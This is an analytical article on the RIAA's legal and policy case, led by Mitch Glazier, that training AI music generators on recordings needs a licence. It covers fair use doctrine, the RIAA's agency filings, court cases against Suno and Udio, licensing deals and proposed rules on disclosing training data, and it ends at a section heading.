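# Mitch Glazier, the RIAA and the argument that training AI on recorded music requires a licence

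## The RIAA, Mitch Glazier and the law at issue, to August 2023

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) is the trade body of the US record labels. It holds that developers who copy recordings to train generative AI need a licence negotiated with the recordings' owners. Training involves copying works into a dataset and using them to adjust a model's numerical weights, so that the model can produce new text, images or sound. Many AI companies reply that US copyright law already permits this copying as fair use, a defence that excuses some unlicensed uses. The RIAA was making its case to federal agencies by January 2020, nearly three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its chairman and chief executive, Mitch Glazier, has since made that case to the press and the public.

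### The association and its chief executive

Late in 2023 the RIAA told the US Copyright Office that its several hundred members account for most of the recorded music that Americans lawfully listen to. The claim appears in the *Comments of the American Association of Independent Music and Recording Industry Association*, filed jointly with the independent labels' association, A2IM. Small labels also belong to the RIAA, but the three major companies dominate its board. Of the 25 record-company directors listed on the RIAA's *Board & Executives* page in October 2026, 18 came from Universal, Sony, Warner or labels within those groups. The RIAA therefore represents companies that own recordings. Performers and songwriters have their own organisations, and their interests only partly match the labels'.

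Glazier, a lawyer, helped draft the Digital Millennium Copyright Act as counsel to Henry Hyde, then chairman of the House Judiciary Committee. The act protects online services from liability for their users' infringement if they remove the material when notified. He joined the RIAA in 2000, in time for its long fight with Napster and the file-sharing services that followed. In *For the Record*, a profile for Vanderbilt Law School, he told Peoples that at a trade association "your job is for people to hate you and not your companies." He became chairman and chief executive in January 2019, as reported at the time by the Recording Academy, which presents the Grammy awards.

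The RIAA's staff lawyers submit its legal filings. Victoria Sheckler, then deputy general counsel, signed the early ones, and Susan Chertkof, senior vice president for legal and regulatory affairs, submitted the 2023 comments. Kenneth Doroshow, whom the RIAA (2024) identified as its chief legal officer, represented it at the Copyright Office. Glazier puts the position in plainer terms. In August 2024, soon after the RIAA announced record companies' suits against the music generators Suno and Udio, he told the Los Angeles Times (*The RIAA, villain of the Napster era, turns its sights on AI*) that the issue was "nonconsensual generative AI", and that developers who train without asking can flood the market with millions of songs a day. To win in court, a label has to fit this argument about consent and fair competition into the Copyright Act.

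### Two copyrights and one defence

Every recorded song involves two works, a musical composition and a sound recording. The composition is the melody and any lyrics, and its author is generally the composer together with the lyricist. The sound recording is a particular recorded performance, and its author is the performer, the producer or both. Labels usually own the recording by contract, while music publishers handle the composition. The Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* states that copyright in the recording is no substitute for copyright in the composition. A developer who copies a track copies both works, so a licence from the label alone does not resolve the publisher's claim.

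Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives each copyright owner the exclusive right to make copies, known as the reproduction right. An audio file on a developer's server can count as a copy even if no person ever plays it. Copying without permission is infringement on its face, so the developer needs a defence. In practice that defence is fair use under Section 107, which courts decide by weighing four factors.

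The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. A judge considers whether the use is commercial and whether it is transformative, meaning that it has a different purpose from the original or gives the material a different character. The second is the nature of the work, since courts protect a song more strongly than a table of facts. The third is how much of the work the copier took. The fourth is the effect on the work's market or value, which can include the market for licences. Judges have no formula for combining the factors. With recorded music, the second and third tend to favour the label, because songs are creative and developers generally copy whole tracks, although courts have accepted complete copies where a new purpose required them. Most of the argument is about the first and fourth.

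### Training a music model

A developer first collects audio from public datasets, private collections or the open web. In their 2023 filing, A2IM and the RIAA cited OpenAI's Jukebox, a 2020 music generator whose developers reported scraping 1.2 million songs, and a much smaller project that used 1,748 pop piano pieces from the internet. The developer then cleans the collection, typically cutting the tracks into segments and converting the sound into sequences of numbers that software can process. The developer may also add labels for genre, artist or mood.

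Training then begins. In one common method, the software gives the model part of a sequence, has it predict what comes next, measures the error, and changes the weights slightly to make the next prediction closer. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In an article on the Copyright Office's later work, Moss (2025) describes the weights as the numerical parameters that encode what the model has learned. Some developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set, such as the isolated vocals of a single singer. After training, a user can type a description and get new audio, and the model no longer needs the original files to produce it.

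According to the RIAA, developers make copies when they compile and clean the dataset, and again during model development and fine-tuning, because they go back to the stored files in each round. Months of returning to the same dataset are hard to reconcile with the argument, made by some defenders of unlicensed training, that these copies are too short-lived to count. But the RIAA was describing other companies' work from outside. It relied on conversations with people at its member companies and elsewhere, and acknowledged that it had "a very limited window" into what developers keep afterwards.

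It is harder to say whether the finished weights are themselves a copy. The RIAA said it believed that models store compressed representations of recordings. Its evidence came mainly from text and image models that had reproduced their training material, and it reasoned that the same must happen with music. In 2023 this was a plausible extrapolation. The Copyright Office later accepted a limited version of the claim, for works that a model can reproduce nearly verbatim. The answer matters, as Moss notes, because if the weights are a copy, anyone who later copies them might also infringe, including people who had no part in the training.

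### What the RIAA said before ChatGPT

In late 2019 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked for comments on AI and intellectual property. The RIAA replied on 10 January 2020 together with the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA), which represents the owners of compositions. Their reply, *Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), already contains most of the later legal argument. They wrote that wholesale copying of recordings merely to train an AI system is "without more" an insufficient basis for fair use, much as wholesale copying to train human students is. They denied that training is transformative by default, and added that three other factors still count even when a use is transformative. They also asked policymakers to recognise a potential market in licences for AI training.

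They did not ask for a new copyright statute, saying that existing law was good enough and that fixed rules for AI would be premature. Two technology trade bodies, CCIA and Internet Association, also told the same inquiry that existing law was good enough, but read it the opposite way and wanted the Patent and Trademark Office to state clearly that fair use permits the ingestion of copyrighted material.

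The RIAA repeatedly used the comparison with students, citing four court decisions against fair use to support it. They concerned a business selling course packs to students, researchers photocopying journal articles, a professor handing out an article without its author's permission, and a test-preparation firm copying exam questions. These cases show that an educational purpose doesn't automatically excuse copying. That defeats the claim that "learning" is an excuse by itself, but the comparison does little more to support the RIAA's argument. In all four cases, people read the copies much as they would have read the originals, whereas a developer feeds copies to software to set weights. The two sides dispute whether that purpose is different enough.

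A rival version of the comparison likens the model to a person who learns by reading a book. The RIAA responded to this version a month later in its *Recording Industry Association of America Response to Comment Request* (2020), addressed to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. It pointed out that the reader bought the book first. This is a good answer to a developer who scraped pirated files, but a weaker one to a developer who buys every album and then copies it for training. Buying an album doesn't include a licence to reproduce it, but the RIAA would need another reason why this particular reproduction is unfair.

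On 15 September 2021 the RIAA made the argument to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that was preparing voluntary guidance on managing the risks of AI. Its *Comments of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2021) repeated the sentence about training and human students word for word. The RIAA asked NIST to recommend that developers use only licensed or public domain material. It also asked for records of which works go into a system, under what licences, and what comes out, because, it said, training happens out of public view and owners can't otherwise detect it.

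A footnote in the NIST comment complicates the claim. In it, the RIAA told the agency to be wary of any recommendation about training material that relied on fair use, because the doctrine depends on the facts of each case. That is sound legal advice, but it also means that no general statement, including the RIAA's, can establish that training always fails the test. The words "without more" also allow for exceptions when a developer can show additional facts.

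The RIAA pressed the point in two filings in autumn 2022. On 29 September, in a further set of *Comments of the Recording Industry Association of America* (2022), it proposed line-by-line changes to NIST's draft, including a mention of infringement among the risks of third-party data. A week later, it named three AI music services in its annual piracy submission to the US Trade Representative, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Record industry clamps down on AI-based music extractors that infringe on copyrights*. The RIAA wrote that, to the extent that these services or their partners were training on its members' music, the use was unauthorised and infringing, and this time it added no caveat about fair use.

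The RIAA did not know whether any training had taken place. In TorrentFreak's *'AI-Powered' Music Mixer Responds to RIAA Copyright Infringement Claims*, the sites' operator replied that one tool used a fixed procedure with no training and that the other, an algorithm from the streaming company Deezer, came already trained. The second answer only shifts the question to whoever trained the algorithm. But the exchange shows why the RIAA wanted records, because its accusation depended on a condition it could not check.

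### From campaign to federal inquiry, 2023

By early 2023 generative AI was getting wide news coverage, and the labels were looking for allies. On 16 March more than 40 organisations launched the Human Artistry Campaign at the South by Southwest festival in Austin. Music Business Worldwide's *Human Artistry Campaign* page describes it as a coalition formed by the RIAA and NMPA. Its members included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Authors Guild and the NFL Players Association. The RIAA's *Human Artistry Campaign Launches, Announces AI Principles* (2023) lists the campaign's seven principles on AI.

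Some of the principles welcome the technology. The first groups AI with earlier musical tools, from the piano roll to the drum machine. Under the third, "AI must be subject to free-market licensing", and developers must have the copyright owner's approval for all content used in training, including content used to train a model they adopt from someone else. Under the fourth, governments should create no new copyright exemptions for AI developers. The sixth calls for complete records of the works used in training. In his statement for the launch, Glazier praised recent developments in AI but said "we have seen the costs before of rushing heedlessly forward".

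None of the seven principles mentions fair use. They state flatly that using copyrighted works requires the owner's permission, which overstates US law, since fair use allows some copying without it. The RIAA's lawyers had been more careful in 2020 and 2021. The principles are best read as a political platform written by a coalition of unions and trade groups.

On the day of the launch, the Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress on the subject, announced its own AI initiative. It held four public listening sessions that spring, and the last, on 31 May, was about music. The agenda, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Music and Sound Recordings Listening Session* (2023), lists Doroshow for the RIAA on the first panel, with representatives of songwriters, streaming services and Boomy, whose app generates songs. According to the Recording Academy, Shira Perlmutter,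 who headed the Office, opened by noting wide agreement on the need for transparency and disagreement about fair use.

The key issue of the afternoon was whether unlicensed training infringes copyright, according to *The U.S. Copyright Office Sessions*, an account on the law blog Internet and Technology Law. Panellists discussed it in light of *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, a Supreme Court fair use decision from earlier that month. Authors Alliance's *Copyright Office Holds Listening Session on Copyright Issues in AI-Generated Music* (2023) reports that no participant argued outright that training on copyrighted music was fair use. The AI music companies said they were willing to take licences, and much of the discussion was about how licensing might work. Neither account attributes a particular argument to Doroshow.

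Authors Alliance, a group that has defended training on text as fair use, suggested that the choice of who took part or the customs of the music business might explain that silence, or that participants may not have felt safe speaking up in that company. A start-up that hopes to sign deals with the labels has good reason not to tell them publicly that it needs no deal. Authors Alliance also raised an example that nobody on the panels had pressed, Infinite Album, which generates background music that changes with the events of a video game. The group thought this was a new purpose, unlikely to compete with individual records.

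The Copyright Office published its questions on 30 August 2023 in a notice of inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023). On training, it first asked where developers get their material, what copies they make and how long they keep them, and whether a model can "unlearn" a work. It then asked when unlicensed training would be fair use. For the fourth factor, it asked whether courts should consider if a model's outputs compete with a particular work, with everything by the same author, or with the whole class of works. The choice could decide a case, because a song generator that never reproduces a given track might still take business from recorded music in general.

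The Office also asked whether developers should need owners' consent before training on their works (opt-in) or whether owners should have to object (opt-out), and whether only commercial uses should require consent. It asked whether owners could license directly or through collective bodies, and whether Congress should consider a compulsory licence, which an owner can't refuse and for which the law sets the rate. Other questions covered what records developers should keep and disclose.

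The notice had drawn more than 10,000 comments by December 2023, according to the Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* page. The law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues* that fair use was the most contentious subject in the comments. Chertkof's joint filing for A2IM and the RIAA was one of them.

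## The case against fair use in the RIAA's 2023 filings

At the end of October 2023, A2IM and the RIAA told the U.S. Copyright Office that developers infringe when they copy recordings for training, that the trained model may itself be an infringing copy, and that fair use is very unlikely to excuse either. Their case is stronger against the copying done for training than against the music the models generate.

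### Copies on the server and copies in the model

Under the Copyright Act, a copy has to last for "more than transitory duration". In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that video data buffered for at most 1.2 seconds did not meet that test. A2IM and the RIAA called the claim that stored training files are just as fleeting "a purely academic argument". They also asked why Google, Microsoft and Adobe promise to cover their customers' copyright liability if the copies don't count. Those promises are weak evidence, since a company confident of winning might still make them to reassure nervous customers. The stored files are much stronger evidence. According to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026), the music generator Suno admitted in court in October 2026 that it took training audio from YouTube, and pleaded fair use.

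The two associations wrote that, depending on the facts, the model itself could be an infringing reproduction, compilation or derivative work. A compilation, such as an anthology, contains works more or less unmodified, while a derivative work, such as a translation of a novel, adapts them. The associations took this distinction from a paper by Katherine Lee and colleagues, and in the passage they quoted, each description is only one possible view of a model.

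Recordings pose an extra difficulty because section 114(b) of the Copyright Act limits the owner's rights to the actual sounds on the recording. A derivative work must rearrange, remix or alter those sounds. To prove that a model is a derivative work of a recording, a label would have to show that the sounds survive in some form in the model's weights, which the RIAA had so far only inferred.

The associations still had practical reasons to argue that a model's weights are themselves a copy. Courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include the model. The associations also warned of "geo-laundering", where a developer trains a model in a country with permissive law and then brings it to the United States. An American court would have trouble reaching copies that a developer made in Tokyo, but if the weights are also a copy, the model itself would be an infringing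 copy in the United States.

A German court has since accepted a version of the idea. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and publishers, in a suit against Suno. According to CMS's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Case Tracker*, the court held that Suno infringed the owners' exclusive right to copy protected songs by keeping those songs inside its model, and the judgment is not final. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) describes the finding as one of memorisation. The ruling helps American labels only indirectly, because it applies German law and GEMA's members own compositions. A model could retain a melody without retaining the sound of a recording of it.

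### Google Books and Warhol

If training makes copies, the developer needs a fair use defence. A2IM and the RIAA wrote that copying works to build a model whose output competes with them comes "as close as a use can come to being presumptively not fair use". To reach that conclusion, they had to address *Authors Guild v. Google*, the precedent developers favour most.

Google scanned millions of library books without permission and let users search them for a phrase, see which books contained it and read a few short snippets. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held that this was fair use. Google had copied whole books, but for a new purpose, to give people information about them, and the snippets were too short and scattered to replace the books. The associations replied that Google did not use its scans to generate new books, whereas a music generator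 copies music to make more music.

The RIAA preferred *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* as a precedent. Lynn Goldsmith photographed the musician Prince in 1981. In 1984 Vanity Fair paid $400 to use one of her portraits, once, as the reference for an illustration by Andy Warhol, who went on to make a series of prints from it. When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company paid Warhol's foundation $10,000 to put another print from the series on a commemorative cover, and Goldsmith got nothing. In May 2023 the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the first fair use factor favoured her. The Court reasoned that her photograph and the foundation's print were both portraits of Prince for magazines to run with stories about him, that the foundation was selling a licence, and that a new style or meaning was not enough to outweigh these facts.

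A2IM and the RIAA argued that the key question after *Warhol* is whether an AI tool's purpose is to generate material that competes with the works it copied. They distinguished *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 decision that allowed Google to reuse parts of the Java programming language, because it concerned functional code. They also distinguished a September 2023 ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, which left fair use to a jury in a dispute over AI training on legal summaries. The judge in that case later revised his ruling and rejected the fair use defence (Bibas, 2025, *Memorandum Opinion*).

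*Warhol* supports the RIAA's argument less than the RIAA suggests. The print on the magazine cover was recognisably Goldsmith's photograph, whereas most AI songs contain no recognisable piece of any particular recording. The Supreme Court also ruled on only one licence and one fair use factor, and expressed no opinion on whether Warhol had been entitled to make the prints. A judge who applies the case to a music generator must first decide whether the use at issue is copying recordings into a dataset or selling new songs.

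The associations quoted a line from a concurring opinion in *Warhol*, that "each challenged use must be assessed on its own terms". They wanted to stop what they called data laundering, in which a research group assembles a dataset and a company then trains a commercial product on it. But a developer can use the same line to argue that training should be assessed separately from output. The associations' best answer is that companies train song generators in order to produce songs. That makes *Google Books* a poor precedent for a company selling generated music, but it doesn't make every new song the kind of substitute the Supreme Court considered in *Warhol*.

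Developers also argued that they needed enormous collections of works. The associations said this made matters worse, because copying more works harms more owners. They said that excusing massive infringement while punishing a small amount would be the reverse of how copyright law should work.

### Lost listeners and lost licences

On the fourth factor, market harm, A2IM and the RIAA wanted courts to consider every potential market for the works in the suit, and what would happen if the practice became widespread. Hundreds of generators might measurably reduce a singer's income even if a single one did not.

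The first of two harms the associations described was competition from AI outputs. They cited the song generator Boomy, which said its users had made 14.4 million tracks, equal to almost 14% of the world's recorded music. But the number of tracks is little evidence of how much people listen to them. In the same comments, the associations wrote that purely machine-made music "has little appeal to genuine fans". They said it could still divert royalties, partly because fraudsters use bots to play it. Such fraud costs musicians money, but it differs from listeners choosing an AI song over a human one.

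Universal has since made the point harder to argue. Its June 2024 complaint against Suno predicted that AI songs would substantially dilute the royalties paid to artists. But on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, Universal executive Michael Nash told investors that the company saw no sign of dilution being a material issue for its revenue, according to National Law Review. A defendant will want to cite that statement, although the fourth factor also covers future harm, and a giant company's revenue can hold up while individual musicians lose work.

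The second harm was lost licence fees. Critics call this argument circular because a label loses a fee only if the developer owed one, and the developer owed one only if the copying was unfair, which is what the court is trying to decide. If courts accepted the argument without limits, the fourth factor would favour the owner in every case, because an owner can always name a price for a quotation or a parody.

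The associations base their reply on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a photocopying case that the RIAA had cited since 2020. Researchers at the oil company Texaco copied whole articles from scientific journals to keep in their own files. A clearing house was already selling companies licences for such copying. In 1994 the Second Circuit ruled against Texaco and counted the unpaid licence fees as harm. A dissenting judge objected that this was circular. The majority answered that courts should count only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". The photocopying licences passed that test because companies were already buying them.

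This narrows the objection but doesn't dispose of it. In 2023 A2IM and the RIAA described the market for AI licences as "emerging", so they were relying on the last part of the *Texaco* test. Some developers may also sign licences mainly to avoid being sued, in which case their payments reflect their estimate of the legal risk and aren't evidence that they owed a fee. The Second Circuit added a further limit in 2006 in *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley*, a dispute over concert posters in a book about the Grateful Dead. It held that an owner can't take over a market for transformative uses by offering to license them. *Texaco* therefore lets the lost fee count if training isn't transformative, but the fee counts for little if it is, so the licensing argument depends on winning the first factor, or at least on not losing it badly.

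### The sound-alike rule

Under section 114(b), a label's rights in a recording do not extend to an "independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the original. The RIAA quotes a 1976 congressional report that applied this rule even where a performer "deliberately sets out to simulate another's performance as exactly as possible". For example, a wedding band could rent a studio and imitate a label's 1978 disco record so closely that nobody could tell the two apart. The band would need a licence for the song, but it would not infringe the label's copyright in its recording.

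If a developer trains a model on the 1978 record and a user generates a track that sounds much like it, A2IM and the RIAA say the exception does not apply. They argue that Congress wanted to leave room for separate performances by people who made their own investment in talent and production, and that nobody performs anything when a model generates a track. The model and its outputs, in their view, are "essentially remixing the copyright owner's sounds" by a more obscure method. They cited two cases, from 2000 and 2010, in which courts refused to treat digitally processed versions of recordings as new sounds.

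The training copy is still a problem for the developer, whoever is right about the output. Saving the disco track to a server duplicates its actual sounds, and Section 114(b) does not exempt that. The dispute is about the later steps in the process. If the outputs are lawful imitations, the label can't sue over them, and the developer also has a stronger argument on market harm, since Congress decided long ago that labels must tolerate imitators. The article *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, in the Houston Law Review, goes further and calls it unconstitutional to count competition from non-infringing outputs merely because they share a genre with the training material.

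The clearest ruling so far went against the RIAA's reading. Two voice actors, Lehrman and Sage, sued Lovo, a company that had trained a speech generator on their recordings and sold clones of their voices. In July 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) dismissed the claim over the clones, holding that copyright does not reach "this kind of imperfect mimicry, even when accomplished using advanced technology". This greatly weakens the argument that only human performers may imitate recordings. The court distinguished the 2000 case that the RIAA had relied on, because that case concerned files made to sound as identical to the original CD as possible. It left open how the law would treat a perfect copy of a recording that an AI built from scratch. It also dismissed the claim over training, but only because the actors had not explained how training works, and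 it let them try again.

*Lehrman v. Lovo* is a trial court's decision about speech, and other judges don't have to follow it. The question is still open for music. A month after the decision, Suno (2025) cited it when asking a court to dismiss part of a suit that the country singer Tony Justice and his label had brought over both training and outputs. Suno argued that its tool generates only new sounds, never samples, so no output can infringe the copyright in a recording. The plaintiffs amended the complaint to add about 100 examples of outputs that copied or resembled songs owned by other people.

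On 20 August 2026 Judge Saylor allowed the output claim to proceed, finding it plausible that Suno had produced something similar from the plaintiffs' songs too. Neither Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* nor Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) reports a ruling on Section 114(b). The claim could survive without such a ruling, because the plaintiffs also own compositions, which the section doesn't limit. Three months earlier a New York judge had dismissed Justice's output claim against Udio because the complaint lacked specific examples, but had given permission to add them, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026).

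The major labels have been more cautious than the RIAA was. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* reports that, in their case against Suno, they are not currently alleging that its outputs infringe, unless evidence shows that these "directly or indirectly recapture portions of the Copyrighted Recordings". This is a sensible way to litigate, because the claim over training copies doesn't need the RIAA's theory of Section 114(b).

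### The AI companies' answer

AI companies argued the opposite in the same inquiry. Anthropic told the Copyright Office that copying works for training is an intermediate step that lets software analyse them statistically and extracts only elements copyright doesn't protect. Google compared training with reading a book and learning its facts and ideas, and said the technical need to make copies along the way should not change the result. Rights holders answered these arguments in a second round of comments. Copyright Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright (Reply Comments)* (2023) disputes both a categorical fair use exception for training and the claim that training copies only unprotected material.

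The argument starts from the settled rule that copyright protects expression but not ideas, facts or styles. Nobody owns a tempo, for example, or the idea of dropping the drums just before a chorus. Udio (2024) later based its court defence on this rule, describing recordings as data that it searches for patterns and insisting that no company controls a genre. If a model keeps only patterns, its songs compete with the labels' recordings just as a new band's songs in the same genre would.

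Whether a model keeps only patterns is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between models. Suno says it has guardrails to stop outputs from sounding too much like any recording in the training set, which suggests that its model could come close to one without them. Even if a model's weights hold only patterns, the dataset used to train it contains the recordings themselves.

A2IM and the RIAA rejected the comparison between AI training and human learning. They objected to the Office's wording, denying that computers make "inferences" or can "learn" and "unlearn" anything. This is the least useful part of their comments, because a court can decide what a developer copied, and why, without settling whether machines think. They could have replied more simply that a developer makes a copy of a record in the legal sense, while a person who learns from it doesn't.

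### "Rarely, if ever"

The Recording Academy joined the two associations for the reply comments in December 2023. They wrote that uses of recordings to develop models that threaten to displace human creators "will rarely, if ever, be fair uses". They argued that copyright exists to promote human creativity, and that music without human authorship does not serve that purpose but replaces music that does. Complete Music Update's *Record industry tells US Copyright Office training AI with existing music is...* (2023) reports that they also rejected the "false and dangerous dichotomy" between AI's benefits and creators' rights.

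"Rarely, if ever" has to allow for exceptions because, as the October comments concede at the start of their fair use discussion, courts decide fair use case by case. The Supreme Court refused in 1994 to presume that commercial copying is unfair, which probably explains the careful wording of "as close as a use can come". The claim is consistent with the concession if it is read as a prediction about generators that compete with their own training material. It fits poorly with software that identifies songs, or with the video game music generator that Authors Alliance had raised that spring. Yet the associations also wrote, without qualification, that "copyright owners' consent is required to train generative AI models".

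Even Lee (2025), who urged the Senate to be cautious about restricting AI, testified that a transformative purpose might not be enough to establish fair use if a model routinely reproduces its training material.

The other tension concerns Congress. A2IM and the RIAA called existing copyright law generally sufficient, but added that, depending on how the technology develops, Congress might need to give owners a new exclusive right over the ingestion of their works by AI models. The two statements are compatible if the second is only about the future. The associations did not say which developments they had in mind, but one possibility is a system that learns from a stream of audio without storing any of it for longer than what the law calls a "transitory" duration. The reproduction right might not cover that system, even if its songs competed with the labels'. Google had told the same inquiry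 that if training needed no copies, it would raise no copyright question, and the associations came close to agreeing when they suggested that a new right might be needed.

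## What the RIAA asks for: consent, negotiated licences and disclosure of training data

The 2023 comments also set out how a developer should get permission to train on recordings and how an owner should find out when a developer hasn't asked for it.

### Consent before copying

When the Copyright Office asked about opt-in and opt-out, A2IM and the RIAA replied that the Copyright Act already requires opt-in consent. They argued that the reproduction right obliges developers to get permission before copying a work, whether for commercial or academic purposes. They said an opt-out rule, which would treat an owner's silence as permission, would need "a fundamental change in U.S. copyright law".

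They made one exception, for developers who can prove fair use. This exception is large because the two sides disagree about whether training is fair use, and if it is, developers don't need owners to opt in. The opt-in argument mainly rules out a compromise in which training is lawful until the owner objects.

The associations' practical case against the opt-out compromise is stronger. Labels already spend heavily on takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Under opt-out they would also have to find their recordings in datasets they can't see and object to each developer separately. A "do not train" flag works only if the developer's software checks for it, and in 2023 developers were promoting several incompatible flags. A flag on a label's own upload also wouldn't cover a copy that a fan posts to YouTube, a problem the associations didn't mention. If flags came into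 use anyway, the associations wanted courts to treat ignoring one as wilful infringement, which carries higher damages.

The associations meant consent from the copyright owner. When the Office asked whether creators who have signed away their copyright should be able to object to training, the associations answered that such creators generally can't sue for infringement, although some who still receive royalties can. In a 2025 statement published by Senator Welch's office, Glazier said that artists deserve to know when their works are used "and determine the parameters". But if a label owns a singer's recordings, the law as the RIAA describes it leaves most of that decision to the label. The associations did want performers to control AI imitations of their voices, under a separate federal law.

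### Negotiated licences

The RIAA wants owners and developers to negotiate each licence. The associations told the Copyright Office that Congress "absolutely should not" consider a compulsory licence for recorded music, under which the law would set the rates. Labels have long dealt with such a licence for internet radio, under Section 114 of the Copyright Act. The associations complained of its below-market rates, administrative costs and restrictions on what services can offer.

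They also rejected extended collective licensing, in which a collecting society licenses the works of a whole field, including works by non-members who haven't opted out. They didn't object to voluntary groups such as Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, or to an antitrust exemption that would let small copyright owners bargain together.

The associations pointed to the industry's recovery from file-sharing as evidence that negotiation works. US recorded music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion a decade later. It reached $8.4 billion in the first half of 2023 alone, and 94% of that came from freely negotiated deals. The labels had licensed full catalogues to businesses as different as Spotify, TikTok and the exercise company Peloton.

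These figures show that labels can license huge catalogues to new kinds of business. They are weaker evidence about AI training, because a developer that thinks it may win in court has less reason to pay than Spotify, which has no plausible fair use defence and must license the music or do without it.

A compulsory licence also has an advantage for performers, which the associations left out. Under Section 114, performers receive half of the royalties, with 45% going to featured artists and 5% to session musicians and backing singers. When a label negotiates its own licence, the developer pays the label, and the performer's share depends on their contract.

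### Large catalogues and the open web

A few large companies control most commercially successful recordings, whereas a language model developer may copy text from billions of web pages, many with no identifiable owner. Giella (2026) notes in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* that a licensing requirement could be difficult to meet at scale.

In 2023 the associations limited their claim, writing "We cannot speak for other creative sectors". By March 2025 the RIAA and nine other organisations had made a broader claim, telling the White House that developers must license any copyrighted works they train on. According to Music Business Worldwide's *What the RIAA, NMPA and other music organizations want* (2025), their examples were OpenAI's agreements with Shutterstock and the Financial Times. Both companies own large, organised archives, so these deals are little evidence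 that developers could reach agreements with the millions of people who own the rest of the web.

The associations said that no "legal, technical, or practical issues" stood in the way of licensing their members' recordings, but a developer also needs permission from the music publishers.

Their best reply is that developers can use less material. Adobe says it built its image generator, Firefly, from licensed, public domain and its own stock images. Meta trained a music generator on 20,000 hours of licensed music, and a reviewer for MusicRadar preferred it to a Google model trained on far more. One reviewer's preference is weak evidence of quality, but Meta had built a working music generator from licensed recordings by mid-2023. Nobody has shown that a leading language model can be built using only licensed material.

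### The deals of 2025 and 2026

When the associations wrote their comments, they could name only a few AI deals, including agreements with Endel, which generates wellness soundscapes. The larger deals came two years later, after the major labels had sued Suno and Udio.

Universal settled with Udio on 29 October 2025. The two companies announced a subscription service for 2026 that would be trained on licensed music and keep users' creations inside the service. Warner settled with Udio on 19 November and with Suno on 25 November. Between the two Warner settlements, the start-up Klay announced licences from all three major labels for a model trained only on licensed music.

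Under Warner's agreement with Suno, artists choose whether AI songs may use their names, voices and likenesses, and only paying users may download songs. Suno also agreed to retire its existing models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno launched their replacements, called v6, on 9 September 2026, after developing them with Warner, BMG and the distributor Believe. Universal and Sony, the two majors without a Suno deal, sued over v6 within ten days. Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that the two companies allege Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music.

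The deals support the RIAA's claim that developers of song generators can get licences. They are less convincing as evidence of a free market, because Universal and Warner granted the Udio and Suno licences while settling lawsuits. The companies announced no prices, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money was for the music and how much was to end the litigation. Klay is a better example for the RIAA because it took licences without being sued by the labels first.

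The dispute over v6 also shows how a right to refuse works in practice. Suno has licences from one major label and several other companies, but these do not allow it to copy Universal's or Sony's recordings. A compulsory licence would let it do so without their consent. The RIAA regards the power to refuse as the point of owning a copyright and the source of a label's bargaining power over price.

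Companies with large catalogues and developers rich enough to pay them are most likely to benefit from licensing. Small developers may struggle to pay several large labels in advance, and small labels have less to offer than Universal. Performers' share is disputed. In June 2026 Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026) reported that the American Federation of Musicians had sued the two labels. Fifteen months earlier the union had joined the RIAA in asking the White House to support licensing.

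Dividing the money fairly would be hard even without that dispute. The associations acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could measure, at scale, how much a particular recording contributed to a model's output, so the parties have to use a cruder measure, such as the size of each catalogue or how often people stream it.

### What developers would have to record

A label can't charge for training or sue over it without knowing that it happened. A2IM and the RIAA therefore asked Congress for a new law, separate from copyright, that would require developers, and people who compile datasets for others, to keep detailed records.

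The records would show what material a developer used and how, where it came from, and why the developer chose it. They would include copies of any licences, identify the company responsible for each stage, and show how far each work contributed to particular outputs. For each recording, the developer would list at least the track title, artist, songwriter, ISRC (a code that identifies the recording), ISWC (a code that identifies the composition), and the P-line and C-line (the notices on a release that give its copyright owners).

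The RIAA attached to its White House submission an earlier filing that it had signed with other creative groups. In it, the groups asked for regular audits and for developers to keep the records for at least seven years after retiring a system. The duty would apply to any system available in the United States, wherever the developer had trained it. The groups also wanted every AI company to provide a search tool for owners to look up their works.

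Developers object to the cost of keeping these records. The associations called the task "fairly trivial" because software could use the ISRC to fill in the other fields, or identify a track from its sound, as YouTube already does with uploads. Streaming services also send labels usage reports every month. This is a good answer for a developer who gets files from a label with the codes attached. But audio taken from YouTube may arrive without them, and most web text has no equivalent code. One of the proposed records, of each work's contribution to outputs, was impossible to keep in 2023, since the associations themselves had said that nobody could measure that contribution at scale.

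The other main objection is that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Developers compete partly on how they choose, filter and mix their data, and a full list would help their rivals. The associations asked for confidentiality only for the copyrighted works, so that disclosure wouldn't spread more copies, and proposed no similar protection for developers' methods. Courts routinely limit who may see records in commercial cases, and such an order would deal with much of this problem.

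### The subpoena

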